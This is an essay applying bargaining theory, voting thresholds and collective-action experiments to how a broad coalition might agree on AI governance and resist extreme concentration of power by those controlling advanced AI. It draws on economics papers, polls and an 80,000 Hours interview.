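In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a commenter asks why we shouldn't exclude fanatics, but adds that excluding people makes it harder to agree on what the AI should aim for. A large-majority test avoids some of that difficulty because it counts Bob's objection like anyone else's, so nobody has to decide whether he is a fanatic.

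### Hidden preferences

Even if nobody were a fanatic, a veto would give people a reason to hide what an agreement is worth to them. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a group that can approve a project only if every member agrees. Each member privately knows how much the project would help or hurt them. As the group grows, the chance that it approves a project worth having falls towards zero, sometimes even when everyone knows that the project is worth having.

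Suppose each member of a group independently has an equal chance of gaining 3 or losing 1 from a project. The group goes ahead if the reported gains exceed the reported losses, and those who gain share the cost of fully compensating those who lose.

With two members, a gainer does better by telling the truth. If she is honest, she ends up with 3 when the other member also gains, or 2 when she has to compensate a loser, for an average of 2.5. If she pretends to be a loser, half the time she collects 1 in compensation on top of her 3, and half the time the project looks worthless and she gets nothing, for an average of 2.

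With 100 members, the project goes ahead if at least 26 report a gain. If everybody else is honest, one gainer's lie will stop it less than one time in three million. She can expect about 2 if she tells the truth and about 4 if she claims a loss. All the gainers have this same reason to lie, and if they all do, nobody is left to pay.

A better payment plan wouldn't solve the problem. If no single report can change the decision, everyone will give whichever report pays best, so all reports have to pay the same. Without outside money, that payment can't be more than zero. The losers then get no compensation, so they use their veto.

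The theorem assumes that every member can refuse after learning their own value, that some members might lose, that members' values are independent of each other, and that the group has to fund any compensation itself. The result is about what happens as the group grows, so it is more worrying for a referendum of billions than for a treaty among five governments.

Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, relax the assumption about independence. In their model, people may know a lot about their neighbours' preferences but little about those of strangers, and the procedure must ignore who made which report. In a large group, either almost nothing changes or some people have to accept a change that makes them worse off. They mention American oil fields, where owners generally agreed that running each field as a single unit was efficient,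 but more than a century after the first discovery, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not fully run that way.

*Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) studies a profit-maximising firm that sells a public good and guards against the worst cases. If the cost per person stays the same as the group grows, the firm is likely to provide the good only when nearly everyone values it highly. So a good that most people want, and that would be worth its cost, may never be provided.

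Large groups can do better when their members' values are correlated. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, gives the example of factories whose emissions harm the ozone layer. New scientific findings change many people's views of the factories at once, so a government that has heard from everybody else can make a good guess about the last person. In his model, the government can pay people who claim to be badly harmed only if everyone makes the same claim. Somebody who is barely harmed thinks this very unlikely in a large group, so has little reason to lie. The group can then reach the efficient decision if the government can absorb large gains and losses.

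Attitudes to an AI agreement would probably reflect both shared and individual concerns. Everyone has a similar interest in avoiding extinction, and evidence about that danger would affect many people's views together. Others would find it harder to know how much a particular agreement threatens someone's religion or career.

### How large a majority?

If we give up the universal veto, we have to decide how many people must approve an agreement. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) treats this as a trade-off. When few people need to agree, they can do a lot of harm to everyone else. When nearly everybody needs to agree, bargaining takes longer, and the last few people can demand large concessions in return for their consent. The best rule minimizes the combined burden of the harm and the bargaining.

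The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. If *s* is the required share of votes, the expected harm to a person from decisions they oppose is 100(1 − *s*)², and the effort of reaching a decision is 4*s*/(1 − *s*).

| Required share | Harm to the outvoted | Cost of deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 4 | 29 |
| 60% | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| 70% | 9 | 9.3 | 18.3 |
| 80% | 4 | 16 | 20 |
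| 90% | 1 | 36 | 37 |
| 99% | 0 | 396 | 396 |

The total is lowest when the threshold is about 73%. If a majority could do three times as much harm, the best threshold would rise to about 81%. If reaching a decision took twice as much effort, it would fall to about 66%. Nothing in this reasoning makes 50% special, and a group may want different thresholds for different kinds of decisions.

AI strengthens both sides of the trade-off. Months of bargaining are dangerous if the blocs keep racing, but a bad agreement about superintelligence could do far more harm than a bad tax law. Buchanan and Tullock also thought that people could unanimously accept a rule that sometimes outvotes them, because nobody knows in advance which side they will be on and everyone will win some of the votes. This argument is weaker if one vote settles most of the future. The threshold for a permanent settlement should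 therefore probably be well above a bare majority.

### Winners who could pay

Economists often use the *Kaldor-Hicks test*, which also allows some people to lose. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed it in slightly different forms in 1939. Under this test, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, but the winners don't have to pay anything.

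The two tests can disagree in either direction. Here are two possible deals for a group of 100 people, with gains and losses in money:

| | Winners | Losers | Total | Kaldor-Hicks | Large majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First deal | 10 gain 100 each | 90 lose 5 each | +550 | Passes | Fails |
| Second deal | 90 gain 1 each | 10 lose 20 each | −110 | Fails | Passes |

The Kaldor-Hicks test is a poor guide for a coalition against dictatorship. A company that seized control of a vastly richer world might easily be able to compensate everyone else, so its takeover could pass the test even if it kept everything. The 90 losers in the first deal would also have no reason to join a coalition to support it.

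A large-majority test can be applied without a common measure of gains and losses. But it doesn't account for how much people lose, so the second deal passes.

### When a majority rejects its own gain

A deal can also fail a vote even though most people would benefit from it. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows this with an economy of 100 people, where 40 work in a sector that a reform would help and 60 work in one that it would hurt. The first 40 would each gain 0.2. Of the other 60, 20 would move into the growing sector and also gain 0.2 each, while the remaining 40 would each lose 0.2.

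So 60 people would gain and 40 would lose. If everyone knew who the winners were, the reform would pass. But the 60 people in the shrinking sector don't know which of them will be able to move. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2, so the expected result is

(⅓ × 0.2) − (⅔ × 0.2) = −0.067.

All 60 vote against the reform, even though they know a majority would be glad of it afterwards. They aren't afraid of risk, and they aren't making a mistake.

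Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that leaves most people worse off. Suppose 90 people are in the shrinking sector, where 20 would gain 0.3 and 70 would lose 0.067. If none of them knows which group they are in, each expects to gain about 0.015 and votes for the reform. Once they find out, they can vote to repeal it. But if voters reject a good reform, nobody learns who would have gained, so mistaken rejections tend to last longer.

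Fernandez and Rodrik think this helps explain the history of trade reform in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey. Authoritarian governments imposed the reforms against the wishes of businesses, which later became the reforms' strongest defenders. A 2004 comment on *Resistance to Reform* adds that a reform may last partly because people move into the activities it rewards. They then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known at the start how they would fare.

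The same thing could happen to an agreement on AI. A government might believe that most countries would do better under joint control but still expect to lose, because it doesn't know what its own position would be.

One way to win such a vote is to promise compensation in advance. In the first example, suppose each of the 60 winners must give up 0.12. This raises 7.2, enough to pay each of the 40 losers 0.18. Each loser then loses only 0.02, and a person in the shrinking sector expects to gain about 0.013. Everybody has a reason to vote yes if they believe the winners will pay.

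### How a coalition finds a proposal

So far we have assumed that somebody puts a suitable compromise to the vote. *United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2020) models how a group might find one. Each party has an ideal point in a space of possible proposals, and approves of any proposal closer to this point than the status quo is. The parties form coalitions around proposals they approve of, and the process succeeds if it finds a proposal with the largest possible support and brings together everyone who approves of it.

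Suppose two proposals would limit AI development. On a scale of strictness where the status quo is 0, one proposal is at 1 and the other is at 5. One party's ideal is 1, and the other two parties' ideal is 4. All three prefer the proposal at 1 to the status quo, but the two stricter parties initially support the proposal at 5.

In the model, a party moving alone will join only a coalition at least as large as the one it leaves. So neither member of the pair will move, and since the lenient party won't accept 5, the three stay divided. If the pair can move together, all three end up supporting 1.

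Moving whole coalitions is always enough to find a most popular proposal when proposals lie on a line. If proposals differ in two or more ways, two coalitions may have to invent a new proposal and leave behind any members who dislike it. Elkind and colleagues prove that repeating this step eventually finds a most popular proposal, as long as the parties can adjust the terms finely enough.

Packages of yes-or-no questions are harder. For *d* such questions, guaranteed success can require compromises among at least *d* coalitions at once, so an agreement covering ten questions might need ten coalitions. Negotiators could make their task easier by turning some of these questions into matters of degree, such as how much computing power a project may use.

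The model leaves out strategic behaviour, including the bluffing that made a universal veto troublesome. Its parties also care more about backing a winning proposal than about getting the best one. In the example, the strict pair gives up 5 for 1 because 1 can win everybody's support. To apply the model to AI, we would have to replace its status quo with the default outcome.

In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) use language models to write the proposals. Their simulations have between 10 and 1,000 artificial agents, each with an ideal sentence of at most 15 words about how to deal with global warming. Software turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings are close together. A mediator picks two coalitions and asks OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for ten sentences that combine their positions. It then proposes the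 sentence closest to the average of the two positions, giving more weight to the larger coalition. The process stops when one coalition contains a majority of the agents.

Reaching a majority took an average of 4.8 rounds with the best set of instructions, 7.5 with a request for one combined sentence instead of ten, and about 42 with random sentences. The agents never formed a majority in some runs where they followed strict rules about what to approve and coalitions required enough of their members to agree before anyone could leave.

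These results show that a language model can search for a middle position quickly, but not that people would accept it. No people took part, and two sentences can have similar meanings but differ on the one word that somebody cares about. Briman and colleagues also leave for future work how to handle agents who lie about their preferences, which matters here because the parties to a treaty on AI would have plenty of reasons to lie.

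### What majorities say they want

Polls offer some evidence of what real people might support, and in the United States large majorities favour caution. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025 for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI*. Of those surveyed, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

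The 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI under certain conditions and people who would never accept it. These groups could support the same pause, but they might disagree about when to end it.

In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 American adults about a more explicit trade-off (*Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, 2025). Eighty percent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI down, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules.

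This suggests that a coalition for slower and safer development would have many potential supporters. It is much weaker evidence of support for a compromise over who controls AI. Neither question asked Americans whether they would give up part of a national lead or share power with China, and people in other countries would have to live with the agreement too. People who want stricter rules may also change their minds once a campaign explains what they would have to give up.

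### Protecting the people who lose

Under a large-majority test, neither fanatics nor the heretics they want to punish can veto a compromise. If nine out of ten people are fanatics, punishing the tenth could count as an improvement for a large majority. A coalition therefore needs limits on what it may do to the people it outvotes.

One option is a cap on losses. In the second deal, 90 people gain 1 each and ten lose 20 each. If nobody may lose more than 2, the winners would have to give each loser 18, or 180 in total, but they gain only 90. The cap rightly rules out this deal, because it does more harm than good. If each winner gained 3 instead, they could give the losers 180 and keep 90. A guaranteed floor works similarly, but it also protects people who were already badly off by default.

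In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposes a safeguard that gives each person meaningful influence over whether an AI adopts preferences that refer to that person. For example, Dave would have a say in whether the AI adopts Bob's wish to see Dave punished, and Bob would have the same kind of influence over wishes about Bob. Cederborg thinks a good proposal needs this safeguard but doesn't claim that it is enough.

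This seems to me a better protection than a universal veto, which would let people block others' prosperity as well as harm to themselves. But the line between the two won't always be clear. A parent's wishes about a child's education concern both parent and child, and a ban on artificial minds affects both the people who want to create them and the people who find them blasphemous. Somebody would have to decide whom each preference concerns, and the majority might use that power to protect itself.

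Some people affected by an agreement can't vote on it. Children have parents who can speak for them, but future people can't bargain or threaten to leave. An agreement could satisfy nearly everyone alive by using up resources later generations will need, or by locking in values they will reject. The test is also hard to apply to future people, because different agreements would lead to different people being born. A particular future person might not exist by default, so we can't always ask whether an agreement makes that person better off than the default would.

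People alive today could appoint representatives for future people. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't veto their decisions. Representatives with more power could block more of the harmful agreements, though nobody could check whether they were right about what future people will want.

Another approach is to leave more decisions open. The agreement could expire unless people renew it, or allow each generation to revise everything except a few basic rights. This would be especially useful if today's majority turns out to be wrong about something important. But it would give whoever is strongest at each renewal a chance to remove protections that weaker parties rely on.

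## Why people who would gain may still not act together

A compromise can be better for nearly everyone and still fail because too few people work for it. Somebody has to organise the coalition, persuade others to join and pressure the strongest parties. This takes time and money, and it may be dangerous. But if the coalition succeeds, people who did nothing will benefit from the compromise too.

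### When joining pays

Let *b* be what a party gains if the compromise replaces the default outcome, and let *k* be the party's cost of joining. The coalition succeeds with probability *P*₁ if the party joins and *P*₀ if it stays out. Joining is therefore worth *P*₁*b* − *k* and staying out is worth *P*₀*b*, so joining pays only if

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *b* > *k*.

The difference *P*₁ − *P*₀ is the chance that this party's decision determines whether the coalition succeeds. If that chance is small, a party can gain a great deal from the compromise and still have no selfish reason to help.

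Suppose eight states cannot win the race to superintelligence but make parts that the three blocs need. If at least five of them withhold those parts, they can force the blocs onto a safer course. Each state would gain 1.5 from the safer course, the same as people with no chance of winning in the earlier example. A state that withholds parts would lose 0.3 in trade.

A state's decision matters only if exactly four of the other seven join. If it thinks each of them has an even chance of joining, the probability that exactly four join is 35/128, or about 27%. Joining then has an expected gain of 0.27 × 1.5 = 0.41, which is more than the cost, so the state joins.

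But if the state thinks each of the others is 90% likely to join, the chance that exactly four join is only about 2%. If it thinks each is 20% likely, the chance is about 3%. Either way, the expected gain is about 0.04 or less and the state stays out. If all eight reason like this, each misses a net gain of 1.2.

The state that stays out because it expects the others to join is *free riding*, benefiting from joint action while leaving the work to others. If it stays out because it expects the others to do so too, it lacks *assurance*. Such a state would gladly be the fifth member, but it won't contribute to a coalition that never reaches five. Evidence that the others intend to join would persuade a state that lacks assurance, but not a free rider.

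In a large group, one person's chance of deciding the outcome is usually tiny. Suppose a campaign needs five million people to succeed, and a woman thinks any turnout between four and six million is equally likely. The chance that she makes the difference is about one in two million. If taking part costs her $100, she can expect to gain from it only if success is worth more than $200 million to her.

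This changes if she cares about other people. Suppose success is worth $1,000 to each of ten million people, or $10 billion in total. A one-in-two-million chance of providing that is worth $5,000. She should then take part even if she cares about a stranger's gain only a twentieth as much as her own. The case for a compromise rests mostly on self-interest, but a mass movement probably also needs its members to care a little about other people.

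### Rulers and divided citizens

The same problem arises when citizens try to restrain a ruler. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argues that a stable democracy needs limits that officials have an interest in respecting. They have that interest if they expect citizens to resist abuses together, which requires citizens to coordinate.

In a version of Weingast's model with two groups of citizens, the ruler can take 6 from each group. Half of what he takes goes to waste, so he gains 3 per group. He fails if both groups resist, but a group loses 1 by resisting, whether or not it works. The table shows the results for groups A and B, in that order, when he tries to take from both.

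| | B resists | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | −1, −1 | −7, −6 |
| A gives in | −6, −7 | −6, −6 |

A does better by resisting if it expects B to resist, and by giving in if it expects B to give in. Both resisting and both giving in are therefore stable, so the same two groups could end up either free or robbed. With these numbers, a group should resist if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other will. If resisting cost 4, for example because the ruler jails protesters, that chance would have to be more than two in three.

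The ruler can do better by robbing only one group. He takes 6 from A, but only 3 survive. He keeps 2 and gives 1 to B.

| | B resists | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | −1, −1 | −7, 1 |
| A gives in | −6, 0 | −6, 1 |

B now prefers to give in no matter what A does. A can see this, so A gives in as well. The ruler gets 2 instead of the 6 he would get by robbing both groups, but he no longer has to worry about resistance.

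In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), the economists Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier explain how rulers such as Mobutu, in what was then Zaire, could impoverish most of their subjects and stay in power. In their model, if one group proposes to remove the ruler, he can punish it and bribe another group to support him. The groups know this, so nobody makes the proposal and he may never have to pay the bribe. Outside income from minerals or foreign aid makes this easier because it lets him offer larger bribes.

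Weingast's remedy is for the groups to defend each other repeatedly. Suppose that if B ever accepts a bribe, A will never help B again, and the ruler will rob both of them in every later round. By accepting, B gains 2 now (1 instead of −1) but loses 6 in each later round. B should refuse if it values the next round more than a quarter as much as the current one.

But repeated interaction can also help a ruler. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, point out that he can rob B next time if B defends A now. B must then trust A to defend B in return, and may not know A well enough to be sure that A will.

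An experiment tested this with 378 people in groups of three, each with one leader and two responders. Some groups stayed together for 50 rounds, some for eight, and others until a roll of a die ended the game. Repetition made leaders less likely to rob one responder and bribe the other, but they still did so at least half the time. In nine cases from eight-round games that the leader went on to dominate, only the bribed player resisted the first attempt. In eight of those nine cases, the leader made that player the next victim.

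When the researchers then shuffled the responders' labels each round, so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted, the bribed players became significantly more likely to resist. Letting the two responders privately tell each other whether they intended to resist also helped a lot, even though they could lie. The bribed player's message mattered most, because the victim already had an obvious reason to resist.

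Communication can help people act together even without repeated interaction. In the experiment in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007), leaders robbed nobody in 7% of cases when the responders couldn't communicate, and in 25–37% when they could. A purely selfish responder who had taken a bribe would ignore the messages, so the improvement suggests that some people will give up money to stop the abuse of somebody else.

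The participants were mostly students playing for modest sums, and a real dictator can inflict worse losses. Still, the results suggest that private communication helps people act together and that repeated contact alone may not be enough. Weingast's model also gives a reason to write down in advance what a ruler may not do. Citizens who have agreed on a clear limit are more likely to recognise a violation at the same time and to expect others to react to it.

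### Staying away from the bargain

Economists have sometimes hoped that bargaining would solve free riding. The *Coase theorem*, based on Ronald Coase's arguments, holds that people will reach an efficient agreement if property rights are clear, everyone has full information and negotiation costs nothing. Under those conditions, if the beneficiaries of a compromise would gain more than it costs, they should be able to agree on how to pay for it.

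Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that the Coase theorem leaves out a step. People first decide whether to take part in the bargaining, and only those who take part can agree to share the cost.

Suppose a flood barrier costs 45 to build and would be worth 10 to each of ten villages. Its total value would be 100, so all ten should want it. But any five villages would gain by building it themselves at a cost of 9 each. Each builder would then gain only 1 after costs, while each of the other villages would gain 10, so every village would prefer to leave the building to five others.

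If the villages can't arrange who will attend, each might leave it to chance. A village is indifferent between going and staying at home only when each village attends with a probability of about 11%. At that rate, five or more villages turn up only about once in 400 attempts, so a project worth more than twice its cost almost never goes ahead, even though everybody knows what it is worth and those who attend bargain perfectly.

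A less valuable project can be easier to organise. If the barrier cost 95, it would be worth building only if all ten villages shared the cost. No village could then free ride, because the project would not go ahead if any village stayed out.

The villages could try to create the same incentive for the cheaper barrier by insisting that they will build it only if all ten take part. But if nine turned up, each would gain 5 by going ahead without the tenth, so the tenth has little reason to believe them. The threat is easier to believe if the nine can wait and try again without much harm. Dixit and Olson find that outcomes in their model range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs rule out the efficient one. They also outline a kind of coercion that would restore efficiency. No one can tax every state for an agreement on AI in the way a national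 government can tax everyone for flood defences.

*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) shows that free riding can survive even when owners can exclude people. This answers the objection that the villages lack a proper property right because they can't keep the others from enjoying the barrier. Suppose two families on an island both want electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together and share the gain equally, each family gains 8.

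Now suppose one family refuses to contribute but expects to negotiate access later. Once the other family has bought a cable, it does better by selling access than by withholding it, and the two split the value of that access equally. The buyer gains 4 from the good cable (24 − 32 + 12) or 5 from the poor one (20 − 25 + 10), so it buys the poor one. The family that refused to contribute gains 10 instead of 8.

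A state might refuse to help pay for an international AI project, expecting the members to sell it access later. The members could threaten to exclude it forever, but excluding it would lose them money. In Ellingsen and Paltseva's model for larger groups, the number of people who join at the start falls or stays the same when latecomers can negotiate better terms.

Small groups have some advantage because each member is more likely to be essential and the others can see who isn't helping. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen use a different model of how people negotiate contracts and find that two parties reach an efficient result even if participation is voluntary, but that with more than two parties, every plausible outcome can be inefficient.

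Members who deal with one another regularly can also withhold help from a free rider later. Sometimes one member gains enough to pay for everything. If one of the villages were a rich port that gained 50 from the barrier, it would build the barrier even if the others contributed nothing.

An agreement among three blocs is therefore more likely to avoid these problems than a movement of several billion people. But people outside the blocs have more reason to want a guaranteed floor, and they would find it hardest to organise.

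### Changing the terms of joining

A coalition can try to change the joining condition, most simply through a *conditional commitment*, a promise that binds only if enough others make it too. Each of the eight states could promise to withhold parts only if at least five sign. A state that signs then gives up nothing if too few others join. Refunds give the same protection to people who must pay in advance, as when a crowdfunding site returns their money if a project misses its target.

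With a refund, a party pays *k* only if the coalition succeeds, so joining pays if

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *b* > *P*₁ × *k*.

This helps most when success looks unlikely. A state that thinks each of the others is 20% likely to sign sees only about a 3% chance that it will have to bear the cost if it signs. Its expected cost falls from 0.3 to 0.01, so signing is now worthwhile. A state that thinks each of the others is 90% likely to sign still expects to bear almost the full cost, so it continues to free ride.

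Raising the threshold to all eight states would deal with the free rider, because each signature would be essential and every state would gain by signing. But one hostile or confused government could block the agreement, and the seven willing states may prefer to go ahead without that government. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and it is still not in force.

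A refund also can't undo some losses. A company that slows down for six months while it waits for its rivals cannot recover those months, and an official who publicly opposes a dictator may go to prison if too few colleagues do the same. A trusted intermediary would help people in that position by keeping their names secret until enough of them had signed.

In his 1998 paper, *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts*, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed going further: if the effort fails, the organiser pays the people who signed. Suppose ten people would each gain 10 from a project that costs 80, and an organiser offers them such a contract. If all ten sign, each pays 9, and the organiser carries out the project and keeps the remaining 10. If anyone refuses, the organiser cancels the project and pays 1 to each person who signed.

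A person who signs gains 1 whether or not everyone else signs, while a person who refuses gets nothing either way. Everyone should therefore sign regardless of what they expect the others to do, so the organiser never has to make the payments.

This depends on the organiser knowing what the project is worth to people. If one person values it at only 5, that person will refuse to pay 9, and the organiser will owe money to the other nine. The organiser can allow for this by requiring only eight signatures, but two people can then free ride. The contract would still prevent everyone from refusing to sign because they expect others to refuse, since anyone could then earn money by signing. For an agreement on AI, a rich government or foundation might act as the organiser, promising to compensate countries that join early if the agreement fails.

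Refunds and payments for failure give a party little reason to join if it expects the coalition to succeed without its help. To attract such a party, the coalition has to make members better off or outsiders worse off. Members could get cheaper access to a shared AI system, or protection against cyberattacks. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with countries that haven't joined.

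The next table compares these remedies for one of the eight states. Each number is what the state gains by joining instead of staying out, given its guess about how likely each other state is to join. Members-only benefits and penalties apply only if the agreement takes effect.

| Terms | Others 20% likely | Others 50% likely | Others 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund | −0.26 | +0.11 | −0.27 |
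| Refund if fewer than five join | +0.03 | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| Refund, plus 0.1 for signers if it fails | +0.13 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| Refund, plus a members-only benefit of 0.3 | +0.04 | +0.41 | +0.03 |
| Refund, plus a penalty of 0.3 for outsiders | +0.03 | +0.33 | +0.03 |

Only the last two make joining worthwhile whatever the state expects. But a members-only benefit may not last, as the island families show, because members will be tempted to sell it to outsiders later. They could reduce this temptation by fixing a high price for latecomers in advance. Penalties can hurt whoever imposes them, so each member may leave it to the others to impose them.

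Penalties also weaken the case for the compromise. A state's decision to join is normally some evidence that it prefers the agreement to the default outcome, but if it joins to avoid a penalty, we know only that it prefers membership to being punished. A coalition of powerful states could use the same method to force everyone else into a bad deal. Penalties are therefore easier to defend when there is independent evidence that most people would benefit, and when the penalty only removes the advantage of free riding.

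### Experiments on shared danger

The joining condition assumes that people calculate carefully. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) tested how people behave when a shared loss is approaching. They gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, each person could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected at least €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it collected less, they risked losing all their remaining money. The researchers ran ten groups at each of three levels of risk.

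| Risk of losing everything | Each keeps if all pay an equal share | Each keeps on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, the groups were right not to pay, because avoiding the danger cost more than it was worth. The 90% groups are more worrying because half of them failed, even though they stood to gain five times as much by cooperating and each member could see what the others had paid. Most of the groups that failed had come close, so they also lost a lot of money they had already contributed.

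A 10% risk of catastrophe from AI may be harder to ignore than a 10% risk in this game, where players had to give up half their money to protect the other half. If a safer course for AI required people to give up only a small part of what they have, it could be worth taking at a much lower risk than protection was in the game. But the experiment suggests that people who believe the danger is low will contribute little, so a group whose members disagree about the danger may miss its target even if some of them are very worried.

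The players also knew exactly how much they had to collect. *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, 2012) studied what happens when players don't know this. Each member of a ten-person group could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed returned €0.05 to each member. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Members could propose a target and announce pledges before contributing.

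When a group knows the threshold is 150 chips, an agreement that everyone gives 15 is stable, because a member who gives one chip fewer saves about €1 and loses €15. Most groups avoided the loss, and groups still did well when they knew the threshold but not how large the loss would be.

When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed and the groups almost always suffered the loss. Above 100, each extra chip cut the risk of losing €15 by only one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the person who paid for it. With the €0.05 return, that person gained €0.20, far less than the €1 that an expensive chip cost. The whole group still gained €2 from the chip, so everyone would have done best if they had all contributed everything.

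The same thing could happen with AI, because nobody knows how much caution is enough. Negotiators can set a clear threshold for how many states must sign, but they can't choose how much safety work will prevent a catastrophe. If a government believes a slightly shorter pause would hardly change the risk, it will be tempted to shorten its own. A firm rule, such as a fixed limit on computing power, would make it obvious when a party did less than it promised, but the other parties would still have to penalize violations.

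### Why almost everyone could lose

In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Hadshar why, if almost everyone would lose from extreme power concentration, including most of the powerful, this majority wouldn't win.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar's main reasons why people may not act together are speed and confusion. Existing checks on power evolved over centuries to restrain people who work at human speed. A large intelligence explosion could be over before institutions respond, and even slower progress could make events hard to follow. People with the best AI systems would understand the situation better than everyone else, and some of them would try to hide what they were doing.

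She adds that other urgent matters would compete for attention, such as war, unemployment and whether AI systems should have rights. Voters who have lost their jobs might ask for larger state payments without thinking to ask for stronger checks on the people who pay them. Even members of the elite might struggle to distinguish ordinary corruption from a change that will permanently exclude them, because they may not know who has the most computing power or what private deals others have made.

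The models above mostly assume that people can see what is happening. Weingast's two groups know when the ruler robs them, and Dixit and Olson's participants know what an agreement is worth. Confusion about such things can defeat a coalition before free riding becomes an issue. It can also leave people who do understand without assurance that others will act. Someone who has noticed a power grab but doubts that others have noticed will expect to resist alone.

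Hadshar says that a small number of soldiers can sometimes take over a country in a coup by controlling the information people receive and convincing everyone that they have already won. The rest of the army could defeat them, but each unit gives in because it expects the others to. An actor with much better AI might more easily convince everyone that it had already won, and would need only part of the army on its side.

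Hadshar's worry that the powerful will buy off their opponents fits the model of divide and rule, in which the ruler's bribe uses up a third of what he gains. But if AI makes the leading group thousands of times richer, a bribe that makes a rival billionaire very happy would cost the group almost nothing. Payments to the public would also cost it almost nothing, and Hadshar fears that many people would sell their political rights for enough money.

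She compares this with countries that depend on oil. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway has remained democratic, perhaps because its institutions were already strong or because it still depends on other taxpayers. There are too few cases here to tell which explanation is right, but the comparison is consistent with Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier's account of rulers with outside income. A government that got nearly all of its revenue from AI could ignore its citizens and would have plenty of money to reward its supporters.

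The loss of people's leverage as workers and soldiers is more serious than any of these problems. In Weingast's game, the ruler would then succeed even if both groups resisted. Each group would lose 7 instead of 1 by resisting together, and giving in would be the only stable outcome. Better communication and contracts can't help people if the ruler can succeed even when they all refuse to cooperate.

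A coalition has to form while people still have something to withhold. They may have more time for this than it seems. Hadshar thinks manual work could become more valuable for a while if AI automates office work first, which would give many workers more leverage before they lose it. They could use that period to strengthen their institutions, but only if they understood that it was temporary.

Hadshar's account seems weakest on the people who are already powerful. The public faces the one-in-two-million problem, but a few hundred legislators, generals, judges and company directors each have a fair chance of making a difference, and many of them know one another. They also have more to lose than most people. Hadshar replies that elites often neglect their own interests, noting that they are divided over AI safety even though a catastrophe would kill them too. She adds that leading companies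 and the US government already seem to be pursuing power for themselves. This is reasonable evidence that elites may fail to act, though it doesn't show that they would still fail if the threat became obvious.

80,000 Hours calls interference with people's understanding the least studied route to extreme power concentration, and acknowledges that human defences against manipulation may turn out to be quite good. AI could also help people understand events and find allies quickly, which would make a large majority more effective than it has ever been. Hadshar warns that the same tools could help people planning a coup.

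Whether people act together may depend on who can read their messages. In Cason and Mui's 2007 experiment, responders wrote different messages when the leader could see them, and leaders used what they read to choose their victims. People who try to organise against an AI company through that company's assistant could have the same problem.

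## Whether the agreement holds when power shifts

Even if a coalition forms in time, its members may later do better by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. A company might accept limits this year because it needs a rival's chips, then ignore those limits in three years once it makes its own. If the rival expects this, it may refuse to sign. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side will later gain by breaking it.

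Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the typical case, in which one state is growing stronger and another is declining. Both would rather avoid a war, so the rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept. But both know that nothing will force the rising state to keep its promise once it dominates, so the declining state may attack while it still can.

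### Fighting before power shifts

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works out how large a shift in power must be to cause this. Suppose two blocs, A and B, could share benefits from advanced AI worth 10 in the coming year and 90 after that. A war would destroy a fifth of the benefits and give the rest to the winner. A has a 70% chance of winning today but will have only 30% next year, after B's new data centres open.

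| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.7 × 80 = 56 | 0.3 × 80 = 24 |
| The most B can credibly offer A | 10 + 39.6 = 49.6 | 50.4 |
| A 60–40 split, if they could enforce it | 60 | 40 |

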